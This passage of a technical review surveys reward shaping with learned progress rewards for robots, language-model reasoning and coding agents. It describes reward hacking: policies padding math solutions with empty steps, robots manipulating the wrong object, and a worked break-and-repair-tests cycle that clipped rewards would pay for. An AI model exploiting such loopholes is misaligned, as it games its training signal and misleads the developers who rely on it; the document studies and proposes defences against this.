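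They then trained this policy for 40 rounds of 126 episodes with various rewards. Robometer used eight frames from each episode to estimate the probability of success at the end. RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model, rated the episode on a scale from 1 to 5. A control reward used the drawer's true position. The researchers determined the outcomes from the simulator's records, which the reward models could not access.

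| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer position | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The result also held on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. After training on the true drawer position, the robot made wrong-object failures in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 20.0%.

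Most failed runs accomplish little and score low. Before training, the reward model, Robometer, gave an average score of 0.32 over all runs, but 0.61 to wrong-object failures and 0.64 to successes. Moderate training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the runs it can replace, so both successes and wrong-object failures increased. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not the object named in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the top drawer, runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher.

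A standard accuracy test does not reveal this fault. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by predicting results in advance. A robot had to stack a bright red cube, with another cube nearby as a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

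Training can also reduce success. In a simpler setup, the policy only chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined the robot's movements. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Wrong-object failures increased significantly in 11 of the 20 runs with this setup.

None of these exploits is a reward cycle. The learned reward arrived once, at the end of the episode, so a robot could not collect it repeatedly. Robometer's published recipe gives a reward at every step, but that reward is the estimated progress, which is at most 1, minus 1. The step on which the model detects success has no deduction, so its reward can be as high as 1, but that step ends the episode and cannot be part of a cycle. The reward at every other step is at most zero, so no cycle can have a positive total.

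The recipe instead creates an incentive to end the episode early. An episode stops when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In runs from the simpler setup, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. On average, it did so about 60 steps earlier in the wrong-object failures. Even in this test, Luo and colleagues added up the recipe's rewards and gave the total at the end. Their experiments show that visual rewards can credit progress on the wrong object, but do not test whether robots find cycles when they receive such rewards at every step.

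The researchers also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. A robot can no longer raise its score by opening the upper drawer, because the images show that drawer in its initial position.

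### Estimates that stay high after a setback

Labels based on time keep rising even when the robot loses progress, such as when a cup slips from the gripper. Nie and colleagues examined 46 failed runs in which the robot lost progress and did not regain it. People had marked moments after the loss when the progress estimate should be lower than before. A model trained only on time labels gave a lower estimate in 41.6% of these comparisons.

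Playing demonstrations backwards only partly substitutes for real setbacks. A reversed clip shows the gripper lowering the cup neatly onto the table, whereas a real drop may leave the cup on its side. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) add in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that reversed clips can show physically implausible events. The negative labels in Robo-Dopamine also come from pairs of demonstration frames in reverse order.

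A missed setback can create a reward cycle, depending on how the reward uses the progress estimate. Suppose lifting a cup raises estimated progress from 0.4 to 0.7, and the robot then drops the cup but the estimate stays at 0.7. If the estimator assigns one fixed number to every complete state and the reward is the difference between these numbers, the robot gets no reward for lifting the cup back to 0.7, because the differences always sum to zero around a loop. But a model that predicts the change at each step directly can predict no change for the drop and still predict a gain of 0.3 for every lift. If the designer uses these predictions as rewards, the robot gains 0.3 each time it drops and lifts the cup, with no limit on the total.

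The running level in Robo-Dopamine limits the total, but repeating the same lift can still push the level past the success threshold. The first lift covers half the remaining distance and raises the level from 0.4 to 0.7. If the model misses the drop that follows, it scores the next lift as covering half the remaining distance again, which raises the level to 0.85. The third lift raises it to 0.925 and the fourth to 0.9625. This passes the threshold of 0.95, so the robot receives the success reward although the cup's actual progress never exceeded 0.7.

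The estimates measured from the start and goal images should counteract this drift. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, using the running level alone reduced success from 85.0% to 70.0%. They attribute this drop to accumulated errors and do not report robots repeating a cycle.

Nie and colleagues aim to stop the model from missing setbacks by training it on real mistakes. People and a language model mark where a run stalls, loses progress or recovers, without assigning percentages. If a robot drops a cup and then recovers, for example, the training penalises the model unless its progress estimate for the drop is sufficiently below its estimates before the drop and after the recovery. Time labels from smooth runs set the overall scale.

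The model trained on both time labels and comparisons satisfied 54.5% of the comparisons in the 46 failed runs. With comparisons alone it satisfied 58.9%, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within a run, which is too little to guide a robot. The combination still missed many setbacks, but it raised the average success rate during training on four simulated tasks from 19.6% with time labels alone to 36.7%. Adding comparisons between whole runs to the time labels instead gave 19.4%, probably because such comparisons do not show when progress was lost.

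These policies received the discount-corrected difference in addition to the task's own reward, with the potential set to zero at the end. Missed setbacks could therefore slow learning but not change which policy was best. The improvement shows that a robot learns faster when its reward falls at the right moments, whether or not the earlier robots were caught in cycles.

A common test of progress estimators does not detect this fault. It measures how well the estimates agree with the order of the frames, so a model whose estimates keep rising while a cup falls can get a perfect score, and a model that correctly lowers its estimate scores lower. Tan and colleagues' best model scored about 0.95 on this test, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also had it judge the outcomes of 180 real runs, including partial successes and failures, and it was right in 92.8% of them. This result is better evidence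 that the model can recognise failure, though it concerns final outcomes and not the moment when progress is lost.

Wang and colleagues instead compare estimates with a target that falls during marked mistakes and rises again during recovery. Their dataset has 3,156 robot recordings, all of which end in success and 263 of which contain mistakes. In a task where the robot scans and stores medicine bottles, their estimator had an average error of 0.033. An existing system called SARM had an error of 0.035 after training on the same targets.

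Even this average can hide missed setbacks, because mistakes take up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task. An error of 0.3 in all of those frames would add only about 0.01 to an estimator's average error on a test set with the same share of mistakes.

Their estimator could also be slow to register lost progress, which would be a problem if a designer used its estimates as a reward. When the images are ambiguous, it assigns probabilities to several progress levels and picks the plausible level closest to its previous estimate. This nearly halved the average error in the bottle task, from 0.060 to 0.033, because the estimate no longer jumped between levels. But if a cup falls suddenly and the old level is still plausible, the estimate stays at the old level. Wang and colleagues did not train a robot on these estimates, so it is unknown how often this delay would let a robot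 keep credit for work it had undone.

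## Step rewards for language-model reasoning and agents

When a language model writes out a solution to a math problem, a second model can score each step, much as a vision model scores a robot's progress from camera images. These scores give the first model feedback before it reaches a final answer. But training usually adds up the scores, so the model can increase its total reward by adding more steps that receive positive scores.

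### Why longer solutions earn more

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested two kinds of reward model. An outcome-supervised model estimates whether a solution's final answer is correct. A process-supervised model reads the solution after every step and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the reasoning so far is to be correct. In training, the writer received 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the process scores r₁, …, r_K of its K steps:

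total = Correct + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

The coefficient α sets the weight of the step scores. The objective has no discount factor and includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Outcome scores made little difference, probably because the training program could already check the answers. Process scores led to lower accuracy than training on correctness alone, and the solutions grew longer, with many more steps.

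In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Its last steps were single words or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42, even though no step can score more than 1.

A score of 0.12 from the process model indicates that the reasoning is probably wrong. The step still raises the total, because a probability is never negative. The zero point is in the wrong place, a problem that the undetermined constant in a fitted reward can also cause.

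This is not strictly a reward cycle, because the state of a written solution is the question plus all the text so far, so no state repeats. The equivalent of a cycle is a kind of step that can be repeated for a positive score each time without changing the chance of a correct answer. Suppose α is 0.1 and such a step scores 0.13. Each repetition adds 0.013, so 77 of them are worth more than a correct answer. Only the limit on the solution's length stops the total from growing.

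A process model could in principle prevent this by lowering its scores to zero when steps repeat. To test this, Gao and colleagues appended nonsense steps to some correct solutions and repeated an intermediate step in others. Both changes produced far higher total scores than the original solutions had.

### Limiting what extra steps can add

Two obvious corrections for length were not enough in the same test. Penalizing length still left large gains from nonsense steps and repeated steps. Dividing the total by length handled both, but failed when the researchers repeated a solution's last sentence often enough, because an average rises whenever the added text scores above it.

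Gao and colleagues proposed two other corrections. The first, called Clip, picks a threshold η and replaces each score r by

min(r − η, 0)

A step that scores above a threshold gets a reward of 0, and a lower-scoring step gets a negative reward. No step can raise the total, so the model gains nothing by repeating steps. If the threshold is well chosen, most steps get 0 and the model learns mainly to avoid errors.

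Another approach scores a solution by its weakest step. Adding a step can lower this minimum but never raise it. To get a reward for each step, let mₖ be the lowest score among the first k steps, with m₀ = 0. Step k receives the reward mₖ − mₖ₋₁, and the rewards add up to the final minimum. The running minimum is a function of the text so far, so each reward is a progress difference with an unusual potential.

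The table applies these rules to scores from the number-sequence example. The first column of results uses only the five opening steps. The second adds three of the nearly empty steps, with scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The third instead repeats the first step ten times and assumes it scores 0.98 each time.

| Rule | Five steps | With three empty steps | With ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 | 14.58 |
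| Average | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Clip, η = 0.9 | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

Clip and the minimum remove the reward for repeating high-scoring steps but don't penalise it. They also favour short solutions, because each extra step could fall below the threshold or set a new minimum. A model could avoid that risk by leaving out a difficult step or putting the whole argument in one step. The separate reward for a correct answer has to outweigh this incentive.

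Delta, the second correction by Gao and colleagues, uses the differences between adjacent steps' scores and drops the last step's score, which the correctness reward already covers. The intermediate scores cancel when summed, so the total stays bounded no matter how many steps the model adds.

The direction of the subtraction affects which scores determine a step's credit. If each step receives its own score minus the previous one, the rewards from that step onward add up to the final score minus the previous score, so the step gets credit for what follows. If each step receives its own score minus the next one, and the last scored step keeps its full score, the later scores cancel and the rewards add up to the step's own score. Training then resembles that of a short-sighted agent, even though the discount factor hasn't changed.

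Gao and colleagues report that Clip and Delta consistently stabilised training for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on the easier GSM8K problems. They also improved a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning alone.

Rewarding differences in the process model's score limits the total reward, but an empty step can still earn some. Such a step could raise the score from 0.6 to 0.7 without improving the solution, earning a reward of 0.1. More such steps could raise the score at most to the top of the scale. A better potential would change only when the chance of success changes.

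One way to get such a potential is to have a second language model finish the solution many times from each point. Let V(s) be the share of its attempts from text s that reach the correct answer. A step that leads from s to s′ then receives the reward V(s′) − V(s). This equals the step's advantage under the second model, because adding a given step to a text always produces the same new text.

Suppose the second model succeeds in 40% of attempts from the question alone and in 60% after the writer's first step. That step earns 0.2. An empty step that leaves the chance at 60% earns nothing, and a mistake that lowers it to 10% earns −0.5. At the end of the solution, V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the rewards total 0.6 for a correct solution and −0.4 for a wrong one. The difference is 1, the same as when only correctness is rewarded. Scoring steps this way therefore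 affects when the writer gets credit but not which solutions earn more.

The choice of second model still matters for learning. If it can solve the problem from every starting point, or from none, V hardly changes until the answer appears, so the intermediate steps get almost no feedback.

Errors in V cancel along the solution, as in other progress differences, if adjacent steps use the same estimate for the point they share. The errors no longer cancel if the designer keeps only the increases in V. With eight attempts to estimate V at each point and a true success chance of one half, a step that makes no progress would then earn about 0.10 on average from noise alone.

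### Agents that can undo their work

An agent that uses tools can delete a file and restore it, or break a program and repair it, so genuine reward cycles are possible again. Chen and colleagues reward their image-searching agent for changes in its progress. When the agent loses a stored record and writes it again, these rewards add up to zero.

The experiment compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter agent. One received the change in progress after each action, another the current level of progress, and the third only the penalties for errors. The table shows how many test episodes each version completed with every piece of evidence in order.

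| Progress reward | 500 main episodes | 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 129 (25.8%) | 31 (15.5%) |
| Level of progress | 113 (22.6%) | 24 (12.0%) |
| None | 119 (23.8%) | 25 (12.5%) |

On the main episodes, the change beat the level by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 5.6. The interval reflects variation among test episodes but not between training runs, because the main runs used a single random seed.

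The advantage over an agent with no progress reward was smaller, at ten episodes out of 500. Part of it depended on extra credit for searches that found some of the required records, without which the agent completed 122 episodes, only three more than the agent with no progress reward. On the main episodes, the agent with no progress reward satisfied the largest share of individual subgoals, 54.1% against 51.8% for the agent trained on changes. On the held-out episodes, the order was reversed.

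It is doubtful that the 3.2 points are due to agents stalling or going in circles to collect the level reward, because the training method does not maximise the sum of rewards over an episode. It gives each action a weight based on that action's immediate reward, then makes actions with positive weights more likely. The episode total only determines whether a group of runs is used in training.

The weight has two parts. One compares the reward with the rewards for other actions taken at a similar stage of the same task. The other depends only on the reward and reaches its limit of ±0.25 once the reward exceeds 0.05 in size. The sum of the two always has the same sign as the reward.

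Under the level reward, any error-free action gets a positive weight once the agent has made some progress, even if the action is useless. An action that reduces progress from 0.9 to 0.5 also gets a positive weight, because the reward is still 0.5. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the useless action gets zero weight and the harmful one gets a negative weight. This could explain the result even if no agent planned to repeat a cycle.

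The weights also don't preserve the cancellation that makes differences in progress safe to reward. Suppose one action loses 0.4 of the agent's progress and four later actions restore 0.1 each. The rewards sum to zero, but the second parts of the weights are −0.25 for the loss and +0.25 for each repair, for a total of +0.75. The comparison with other actions may reduce or increase this total, depending on those actions' rewards.

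Even so, the agent has no incentive to cause the damage. Each weight affects only its own action, so the action that causes the damage gets no credit for the repairs and always becomes less likely. This protection comes from short-sightedness rather than telescoping, and it has the usual drawback that the agent also learns to avoid necessary setbacks, such as removing a bad record before writing a better one.

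In a separate comparison with a 7-billion-parameter agent, the full method completed 60.0% of episodes, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training on whether the final answer was correct. Changing only the reward gave 54.0%, and changing only the update rule gave 53.5%. These larger gains show that progress rewards and per-action weights are useful together. The comparison didn't test whether rewarding changes in estimated progress works better than rewarding the estimate itself.

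### Breaking tests and repairing them

Progress is easier to measure objectively in software, because tests can run after every edit. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to fix reported bugs and to write whole code repositories from a specification. It repeats each edit in a copy of the agent's workspace and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working, so testing hardly slows the agent down.

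For bug fixing, the potential has two parts. The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found, with 0.2 for seeing a file's path and 1 for seeing its contents. Each file keeps its highest value, so looking at it again earns nothing. The second part is

p − 0.1·[any regression] − 0.5b

Here p is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The bracket is 1 if b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The first part has a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.2. The reward for each step is the plain change in the weighted sum, so an agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gets zero total reward for those two changes.

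This reward seems to help. A 9-billion-parameter agent solved 63.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, compared with 59.4% without either part of the progress reward. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 39.3% with the reward and 34.7% without it. The researchers evaluated a checkpoint every five training steps and reported the best one, which may inflate all the results.

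For whole repositories, the reward has a different form. There can be thousands of tests, so the researchers count passing tests instead of taking shares, and they limit how much a single step can earn or lose. If M is the number of tests that pass, the reward is

r = 0.1 × clip(change in M, −6, +3)

The clip function limits each change to between −6 and +3. It is meant to stop large jumps from dominating while keeping a stronger penalty for regressions. Cui and colleagues argue that differences "naturally prevent reward hacking", including deliberate breaking and repairing. That is true of the bug-fixing reward, but the clipping limits remove the guarantee.

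Suppose an agent breaks 30 tests with one edit and then repairs them one at a time. Breaking them reduces its reward by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, because the penalty is capped at six tests. The 30 repairs earn 0.1 each, or 3.0 in total. The repository is back where it started, and the agent has gained 2.4. The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the edits.

| Behaviour | Loss from breaking | Gain from repair | Sum |
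|---|---|---|---|
| Break 30 at once, repair one at a time | −0.6 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Break 30 at once, repair three at a time | −0.6 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Break 30 at once, repair all at once | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Break 6 at once, repair one at a time | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Break 30 one at a time, repair all at once | −3.0 | +0.3 | −2.7 |

After a single breaking edit, the cycle's rewards have a positive sum only if the agent repairs more than six tests over at least three steps. An agent could produce such a cycle by deleting ten independent functions with one command and restoring them separately, but not by misplacing a bracket in a shared file, because correcting the bracket repairs every test at once.

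Merging some test runs closes part of this gap. When consecutive edits change exactly the same files, the training program may run the tests only after the last edit and divide the net change equally among the edits. Damage and repairs within one file can then cancel out without being measured. But repairs to different files are still measured separately, and merging saved only about three test runs per episode, while roughly 27 still took place.

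The limit on losses causes the problem. If the designer limited only the gains, an agent would be penalized in full for any damage and could regain at most that amount by repairing it, so no cycle could have a positive sum. Limiting gains still distorts the task, because the agent earns more by splitting its work into small edits. One edit that makes 30 new tests pass earns 0.3, while ten edits that each make three new tests pass earn 3.0 in total.

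A designer can safely reduce large jumps in reward by compressing the potential before taking the difference. For example, the reward could be the change in log(1 + M). Going from 70 to 100 passing tests then earns much less than 30 times the reward for the first passing test, and falling back to 70 loses exactly the amount gained. A slow repair and a fast one also earn the same total reward.

### How much of the payment reaches the breaking step

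A positive sum around a cycle matters only if the learning method passes the later gains back to the action that starts the cycle. Cui and colleagues do this weakly. The process credit for step t, apart from a penalty for badly formatted tool calls, is

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2(0.9rₜ₊₁ + 0.9²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The step that breaks 30 tests gets a direct reward of −0.6. If the agent repairs one test on each of the next 30 steps, the bracket adds about 0.17, so the credit is −0.43. If it repairs three tests on each of the next ten steps, the credit is −0.25. Even an endless series of steps with the maximum reward of 0.3 would add only 0.54, so the credit for breaking six or more tests at once is always negative.

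An agent that maximised the ordinary discounted sum with γ = 0.99 would gain about +2.0 by breaking 30 tests and repairing them one at a time. The reward equation therefore does contain a cycle worth repeating, but the small weight on later steps keeps it from being attractive.

The agent also receives credit for the final outcome. If an episode succeeds while most others on the same task fail, every step in it may get +0.8, including the one that broke the tests. That step then has a total weight of about +0.37 and becomes somewhat more likely. A harmless step in its place would have received +0.8, so over many episodes training should still favour the harmless step.

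The measurements show no sign that the agent trained with progress rewards broke and repaired tests to earn reward. On NL2Repo-Bench, one of the two repository-writing benchmarks, it averaged 90.2 turns and scored 33.1, compared with 124.3 turns and a score of 28.0 for an agent trained without progress rewards. An agent that spent its time on repair cycles would probably need more turns. But the researchers did not compare the clipped reward with an unclipped one, so their results don't show whether clipping helped or did harm.

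### What group comparisons do to shaping

Many methods for training language-model agents run several attempts at the same task and compare them. The best-known is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It takes each attempt's total reward, subtracts the group's mean, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight for every action in that attempt.

These comparisons give no information when all the attempts fail. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) use progress rewards to learn from such groups. They built 1,170 computing tasks by generating a complete, correct solution in code and then damaging the files the agent receives. In one task, the agent must assemble a clean sales database from six months of messy records. Because the correct intermediate states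 are known, the code can compute a progress level Φ between 0 and 1 after every turn.

The total reward for an attempt that ends in state s_T is

R = [success] + 0.25Φ(s_T)

The second term is 0.25 times the sum of all the changes in progress, which equals the final potential because every task starts with Φ = 0. Proper potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep it because the guarantee conflicts with this way of training.

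With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every attempt's total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes this term. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged therefore has no effect on a method that compares only total rewards. For such a method to learn from a group in which every attempt fails, the designer has to give unfinished work some credit at the end.

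Keeping the final potential changes the objective to a limited extent. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so a failure never earns more than a success. But a policy that succeeds less often can still earn more on average. Suppose one policy always finishes the work but never submits it, and earns 0.25. Another submits correct work 19% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful, so it averages 0.19 × 1.25, or about 0.24. The policy that never succeeds therefore earns more. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Finished but unsubmitted work does occur, since one of their example attempts reached Φ = 1 and earned no success reward.

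Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the other safeguard, the small coefficient of 0.25. In a group without a success, the coefficient multiplies every reward, so it cancels in the division. Two failed attempts that end at 0.69 and 0.70 get the same weights, −1 and +1, as two that end at 0 and 1. An error in the progress measure can therefore have its full effect on tasks where no attempt succeeds. Hu and colleagues consider this safe in their case because their measure comes from the known solution, a protection that a learned estimate would not have.

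The division keeps the order of attempts within a group, and repeated damage and repair still add nothing to an attempt's total. Damage and repair no longer cancel if a method standardises each step's reward before adding the rewards up. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 at a stage where rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, then regains it at a stage where the mean is also zero but the standard deviation is 0.05. The standardised rewards are −0.5 and +2, so the cycle gains 1.5. Cui and colleagues avoid standardising steps across attempts for other reasons, including that it compares steps from unrelated situations and introduces a bias related to length.

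The training rule of Hu and colleagues does give different weights to different turns, but in a way that preserves the cancellation. The weight for turn t starts from the rewards still to come, which are the success reward plus

0.25[Φ(s_T) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)]

If a turn damages the work and later turns repair it, the damage and repair cancel in this difference, so the damaging turn gains nothing. The rule then subtracts the group's average for the same turn number. Neither Φ(sₜ₋₁) nor the turn number depends on the action the agent is about to choose, so the subtraction mainly reduces noise. It can also remove the signal. If only one attempt in the group lasts until turn t, its reward equals the average and its weight is zero.

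Comparing every turn with a single average for whole attempts works less well. Suppose progress rises by 0.2 on each of four turns. Ignoring the coefficient, the totals from each turn onward are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the average attempt gains 0.5, the last two turns get negative weights although they advanced the task as much as the first two. This averages out over many attempts because the number subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent does, but a group has only 24 attempts.

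Hu and colleagues compared these choices using a 9-billion-parameter agent on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks. The agent had five attempts at each task, each graded between 0 and 1.

| Training reward | Average grade | Average of best grades | Tasks fully solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Change in progress, one average per attempt | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
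| Change in progress, one average per turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Level of progress | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |

Progress rewards raised the average grade and reduced the compute needed for training. A training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with rewards for success only, compared with 9.0 for the full method, because the program kept discarding groups in which every attempt had the same reward. The evidence for a difference between rewarding changes and rewarding levels is much weaker, since their average grades were equal and they differed by only one solved task.

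The level reward also used a discount factor γ of 0 instead of 1, so two things changed at once. At γ = 0 an agent does not plan to stay in a good state, yet the agents trained on levels produced longer attempts and more often ran out of room before submitting. A likely reason, which also applies to Chen and colleagues' agents, is that the level reward reinforces whatever an agent does while its work is in good condition, including actions that bring it no closer to submitting.

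## Making an arbitrary learned bonus safe

Hu and colleagues could compute progress from a known solution, so their reward was a difference of potentials. A bonus learned from people's judgements may credit particular actions, or count steps forward and ignore steps back, and then no potential reproduces it. Such a bonus may still contain useful advice, so several researchers have looked for ways to use it without changing which policy is best.

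### Splitting a reward in two

It helps to know first how far a bonus is from being potential-based. Jenner and colleagues answer this with a form of calculus on the graph of an environment's states and moves. The gradient of a potential Φ gives each move from s to s′ the number γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the usual shaping term. The divergence of a reward function at a state is the sum of the rewards for moves out of that state, minus γ times the sum of the rewards for moves into it. (The general definition allows weights for states and moves, which are all 1 here.) In a finite environment, every reward function splits in exactly one way into two parts:

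reward = gradient of some potential + remainder

The remainder has zero divergence at every state. The gradient adds the same amount to every endless run from a given state, so only the remainder can make the reward favour one behaviour over another.

The last three squares of the corridor are enough for an example. The agent can move 1→2, 2→1 and 2→3, and once it reaches the goal it stays there (3→3). Let γ be 0.9, and let the bonus be 1 for each move right and 0 otherwise. Call the remainder's values on these four moves a, b, c and d. Zero divergence on the three squares requires

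a = 0.9b

b + c = 0.9a

d = 0.9(c + d)

If b is 1, the other values are a = 0.9, c = −0.19 and d = −1.71. Every possible remainder in this environment is a multiple of that pattern.

To find the right multiple, we first multiply each number in the pattern by the bonus for the same move and add the results, which gives 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.71. This sum is always zero for a gradient, so only the remainder contributes to it. We then divide 0.71 by the sum of the pattern's squares, 4.77, to get a multiple of about 0.149.

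| Move | Bonus | Gradient part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The remainder gives a positive reward for moving in either direction between squares 1 and 2, and a negative reward for finishing and for every step after that. From square 1, pacing between the two squares forever is worth 1.41 under the remainder, and walking to the goal is worth −1.95. The difference, 3.36, is exactly the same under the whole bonus.

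The task's own reward also has a remainder. A reward of G for reaching the goal contributes −0.19G to the same sum, to which the bonus contributed 0.71. The two cancel when G is about 3.7, which is also the goal reward at which the best policy switched from pacing to finishing in the earlier discussion of this bonus. The incentives to finish and to pace are therefore the same pattern with opposite signs, so subtracting a potential cannot remove one and leave the other.

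In larger environments, the designer finds Φ by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. Different weights would change the numbers in the remainder but not the gap between two endless behaviours. Jenner and colleagues developed the split to compare reward functions, not to repair them. The size of the remainder only roughly indicates how dangerous the bonus is. A small remainder can still change the best policy if the task's reward is also small, and a remainder can come from favouring one exit over another instead of from a cycle.

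A test that needs less computation compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, which Jenner and colleagues call diamonds. If a bonus is potential-based, both routes in every diamond have the same discounted total. A bonus that passes this test is guaranteed to be potential-based if γ is below 1 and any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later, as they can on an open grid. The three squares above don't meet this second condition, because moving to the goal and turning back can't lead to a common state one step later. They contain no two different routes to compare, so the test can't detect a bonus that makes pacing attractive.

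### Potentials that change over time

The simplest extension keeps the form of potential-based shaping but lets the potential change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, define the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The intermediate potentials cancel as before. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s at time t by Φ(s, t), and the order of the actions stays the same.

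The program has to use the potential a state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose the agent reaches square 2 while the square's potential is 2, and retraining then lowers that potential to 1. The next shaping reward must still subtract 2, or the agent keeps a point it should have lost. This is easy when the agent learns from each step once. Bahrpeyma separately examines when such guarantees hold with replay buffers, which store old steps for reuse, and with other parts of modern training.

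Devlin and Kudenko prove that the agent can settle even if the potential has not, though some researchers had thought otherwise. They tested agents with random potentials that never settle. They also show that, unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a set of starting estimates, because starting estimates cannot reflect later changes. A designer can therefore keep influencing where the agent explores.

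This covers a progress estimator that keeps learning during training, such as the one Müller and Kudenko used for simulated robots. It does not cover advice about actions, because the potential shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action too:

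F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. The discounted sum over an endless run is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is its estimate under the shaped reward.

Without this correction, the agent can learn to do the opposite of what it was advised. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 at the goal, moving right from square 1 is worth 9 and moving left is worth 7.29. If an adviser gives moving right a potential of 3 and moving left a potential of 0, the shaped values are 6 and 7.29, so an agent that picks the higher value goes left. Adding the potentials back restores 9 and 7.29. It also makes the agent follow the advice at the start of training, when its estimates are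 all zero.

The correction suits agents that choose actions by comparing their values. Many methods for training language models adjust action probabilities directly, so they have no such comparison to correct.

Potentials are also an awkward way to express a bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent takes it again there, the undiscounted shaping reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for that step.

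### Converting any bonus into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore let the expert specify the bonus directly and had a program learn a matching potential. If B(s, a) is the bonus, the program treats −B as a reward and learns its value function Φ while the agent is learning the task. After each step it makes the update

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where β sets the speed of learning. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) averages B(s, a). The agent then receives the expert's bonus on average, in the form of a difference of potentials. Φ has to learn faster than the agent's own value estimates for this to work.

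The researchers argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions, because the shaping rewards then add up to minus the initial potential, which is zero. In their experiments on the 20-by-20 grid where the plain bonus trapped agents in a cycle, agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents without advice. The next table shows how long agents balanced the pole in cart-pole at the end of training, out of a maximum of 10,000 steps.

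| Advice | Average steps, best γ for each method | Average steps, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Plain bonus | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus itself as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Converted bonus | 9,982 | 8,662 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory. If the shaping reward averages B, an agent that sums that reward should have the same incentives as one that receives B directly, including any incentive to repeat a cycle.

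Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in 2020. From time t onward, the shaping rewards add up to minus the current potential, −Φₜ(s, a). The original argument used the initial potential, which is right only for the first step of training. Because Φ is minus the value of all future bonuses, the shaped value of an action is its value for the task plus the value of the bonuses that follow, even if Φ starts at zero.

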